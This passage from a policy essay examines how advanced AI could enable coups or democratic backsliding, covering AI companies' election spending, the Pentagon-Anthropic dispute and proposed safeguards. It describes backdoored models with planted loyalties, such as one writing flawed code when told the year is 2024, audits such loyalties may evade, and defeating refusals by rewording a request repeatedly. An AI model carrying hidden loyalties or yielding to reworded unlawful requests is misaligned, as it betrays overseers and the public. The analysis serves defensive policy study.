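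Some of the tools for backsliding already exist. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines American agencies using legally purchased data to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. In this scenario, fake accounts run by AI join protest organisers' chat groups, and face recognition identifies the members when they arrive at the protest. After interviewing police, former intelligence agents and people in AI companies, Ball concludes that only policy and budgets now prevent this. That may be true of the surveillance, but human officers still have to make the arrests in the scenario.

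Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that Hungary was no longer really considered a democracy. Hungarians have since voted Viktor Orbán out, so a leader can weaken many checks on their power and still lose an election. To make backsliding more permanent, AI would have to help a leader prevent such a defeat or stay in power despite it.

### How the five premises change

| Premise | Election enforcement today | Advanced AI |
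|---|---|---|
| Stake and control | Incumbents and some platform owners | Also generals and heads of AI companies |
| Automation | Fewer people who can refuse | Possibly nobody who can refuse |
| Tilt | Challengers lose votes | Opponents have much weaker AI |
| Duration | Until the swing is large enough | Possibly no later election to lose |
| Failed safeguards | Courts and commissions act too late | Nobody has to carry out their orders |

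The premise about stake and control stays almost the same, although it would apply to more people. The premise about automation changes most. India's takedowns and electoral roll revision and Uganda's social media block all needed engineers, clerks or companies that could have refused, whereas in the world the coup argument describes, a leader might not need any of them.

A million clerks would each decide whether to carry out an order, but a million copies of one model have the same training, so they would mostly comply together or refuse together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about accidental failures, and cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Uniformity could also protect people, because if a model reliably refused an order, a leader couldn't pass it to a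 more compliant copy.

How much advanced AI favors one side would depend mainly on who has access to it. In a coup, AI would matter most for planning, hacking and force, since votes hardly matter. An elected leader who is eroding democracy still has to win elections and political fights, and could use AI for strategy and persuasion. If the opposition had equally good models, the leader would lose much of that advantage.

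The advantage could also last much longer. Forethought compares AI to oil. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those that tax their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might have just as little reason to keep its citizens prosperous. In the extreme case, AI systems could continue pursuing a ruler's aims indefinitely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a sceptical analysis of catastrophic scenarios, objects that concentrated power doesn't by itself mean permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting concentrated power would fail. The coup argument's explanation is that courts, elections and strikes work only because people can withhold their labour or obedience, but this assumes that AI has already replaced those people. Unlike the premises of the election argument,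 which could each fail separately, the coup argument's premises about duration and failed safeguards depend heavily on its premise about automation. Somebody who doubts that premise should therefore doubt most of the conclusion.

### What AI companies have at stake

AI companies have a large financial interest in who writes the laws on AI. In the 2026 American midterms, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on a campaign but can't coordinate with the candidate.) The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

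A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

The companies plainly have a stake in these elections, but their spending gave them little control over the results. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate in a New York primary who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general election race where it spent the most. By Sledge's count, a week before the vote only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election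 races, apparently because the public had turned against the industry.

AI companies control their models. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies used new models internally for months before releasing them, and the leading companies still have stronger models than any they sell. Holding a model back for testing is often sensible, but it also gives a few people access to abilities that nobody else has, and outsiders have trouble finding out how far ahead the unreleased models are.

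### What governments have at stake

The US government has gained influence over which models the public gets. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

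In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Checking powerful models before release is reasonable, and Forethought itself wants more government oversight. But an administration with unpublished criteria could delay a model because its developer had funded the administration's opponents, and the developer would struggle to prove that this was the reason. There is no evidence that this has happened.

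Anthropic's open conflict with the government was partly about domestic surveillance. Its contracts with the Pentagon banned using its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February. Within days Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government first punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

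Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court observed that restrictions in Claude had repeatedly blocked tasks government users requested. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one.

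Both sides had a serious argument. If a supplier can forbid lawful operations, an unelected company has a veto over part of the armed forces. But if the supplier gives up every restriction, the only remaining limit is the law as the administration reads it. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so a rule that AI must obey the law would not have settled the dispute. As Ball points out, federal agencies can legally buy the data they would need to identify the people behind anonymous accounts.

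### Objections and replies

Rival companies and states might prevent any one group from becoming dominant. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous than several, but expects the number of leading projects to fall. Training costs are rising, and the first company to automate its own research could pull away. For now, there are still several strong companies.

Rivals also protect the public only if they use their strength to do so. The Pentagon lost one supplier when Anthropic refused, but OpenAI signed almost immediately. How much protection this removed depends on the terms OpenAI accepted. Foreign rivals are an even weaker check on domestic power, because they have little reason to defend another country's voters, and fear of them is one of the best excuses for rushing AI into the army.

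Slow adoption is a better objection, at least to the scenario of a sudden military coup. Armies test equipment for years, and ministries are slow to change software. Forethought replies that a plotter needs only part of the armed forces, and that war or the threat of war could speed up deployment. Democratic backsliding doesn't require robot soldiers. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude also suggests that AI had already become hard to replace quickly. Still, if adoption takes decades, governments will have much more time to find and fix the dangers.

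It may also be hard to build AI whose loyalty a plotter can rely on. Davidson accepts that hidden loyalties are currently crude. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic made a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that someone who could try a million inputs would probably expose such a model. But Davidson adds that anyone who thinks AI might develop secret aims by accident should find it even more plausible that a skilled team could plant them on purpose.

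This argument is persuasive that hidden loyalties are possible, but less persuasive that a plotter would trust them. A failed coup can mean prison or death, and the plotter couldn't rehearse it under real conditions. A president who persuades a ministry to use AI that openly follows presidential instructions avoids part of this problem, because the president can try it on small tasks first.

Other critics think the larger danger is AI that pursues aims nobody gave it. Most work on catastrophic risks from AI has focused on this possibility. The two dangers overlap, because a leader might seize power with AI that only seemed loyal and then lose control of it. Audits and strong computer security would help against both.

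The goals of preventing an AI-enabled coup and keeping control of AI conflict over whether to merge AI development into a single national project. Such a project could avoid a race between companies and guard its models better, which would reduce the risk of losing control. It would also leave no independent company with the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties. Forethought advises against merging unless other risks make it necessary. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is ten times as dangerous as a coup might reasonably favor merging.

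### Safeguards and their election counterparts

| Safeguard | Counterpart in elections | Adopted by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for government use | Published takedown orders and matching rules | Some company policies, but not the US release framework |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Officials who can refuse | Partly, and the Pentagon treated refusals as a risk |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outside inspection of voting software | Mostly still research |
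| Several suppliers | Many separate election offices | In practice, because several companies compete |
| Shared access | Voter data open to all parties | For released models, not for the strongest |

Forethought wants governments to adopt a rule that their AI must not serve partisan interests. The rule would help in elections even without advanced AI. It would let a ministry use software to search for fraud, but not for opposition videos. Companies have published some rules of their own. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Anthropic prohibits helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI prohibits eroding civic participation.

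Forethought considered contract terms especially durable because a government can't change them alone. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic kept its terms, but the government could avoid them by taking its business to another company. Terms that every major supplier shared, or that a legislature had written into law, would be harder to avoid.

AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the check that people provide now, but it needs to refuse consistently. Suppose a model refuses an illegal request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An official who rewords the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the model to comply at least once. Asking 100 human officials would give 100 people a chance to report the request. Refusals therefore need permanent logs, reviewed by someone the official doesn't control, as Forethought also recommends.

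*PowerBench* tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that depends on who asks and in what language. Language may well matter. In a study the paper cites, eight models generally favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when the researchers prompted them in Mandarin.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as unlawful. If every AI system deferred completely to one court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself. People today can ignore a judge's ruling if it is plainly outrageous, but such a body wouldn't face that limit. Forethought suggests testing the rules on a huge number of disputed and even absurd cases before deployment, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

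In an audit for hidden loyalties, independent experts would examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code used to train it. Brazil similarly lets outsiders inspect the code of its voting machines. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) warns that auditors who can only question a model from outside may miss a narrow loyalty that someone has planted. The auditors may also have much weaker AI than the company they are checking.

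Using several suppliers limits the damage one disloyal system can do, much as separate county offices limit what one dishonest clerk can do in an American election. This only works if the suppliers are independent. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats this as a hitting-set problem, which means finding the smallest group that can block every way of recovering from a takeover.

For example, a country might have three ways to stop a rogue military system. Supplier A can shut it down, supplier B can provide a replacement, or army engineers can disconnect it. If both suppliers depend on the same cloud company, a plotter needs to control only that company and the engineers' commander. Adding a supplier C that uses the same cloud company doesn't make the plot harder, but if C has its own computers, the plotter has to control C as well.

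Having more suppliers can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems spread accountability among many organisations, while systems under central security agencies often escape formal oversight. A government that buys from five companies still needs one named official who is responsible for how it uses their models.

Sharing access to advanced AI would keep an incumbent from being the only one with the best strategic advice. Forethought proposes making most such abilities public, or at least giving them to company staff, auditors and legislators from every major party. It would restrict weapons research much more tightly and give hacking tools first to people who defend important systems. Election rules that give all parties the voter roll at the same time are similar. Early government access to new models follows this principle only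 if the opposition gets access too, because giving access to the executive alone strengthens the incumbent.
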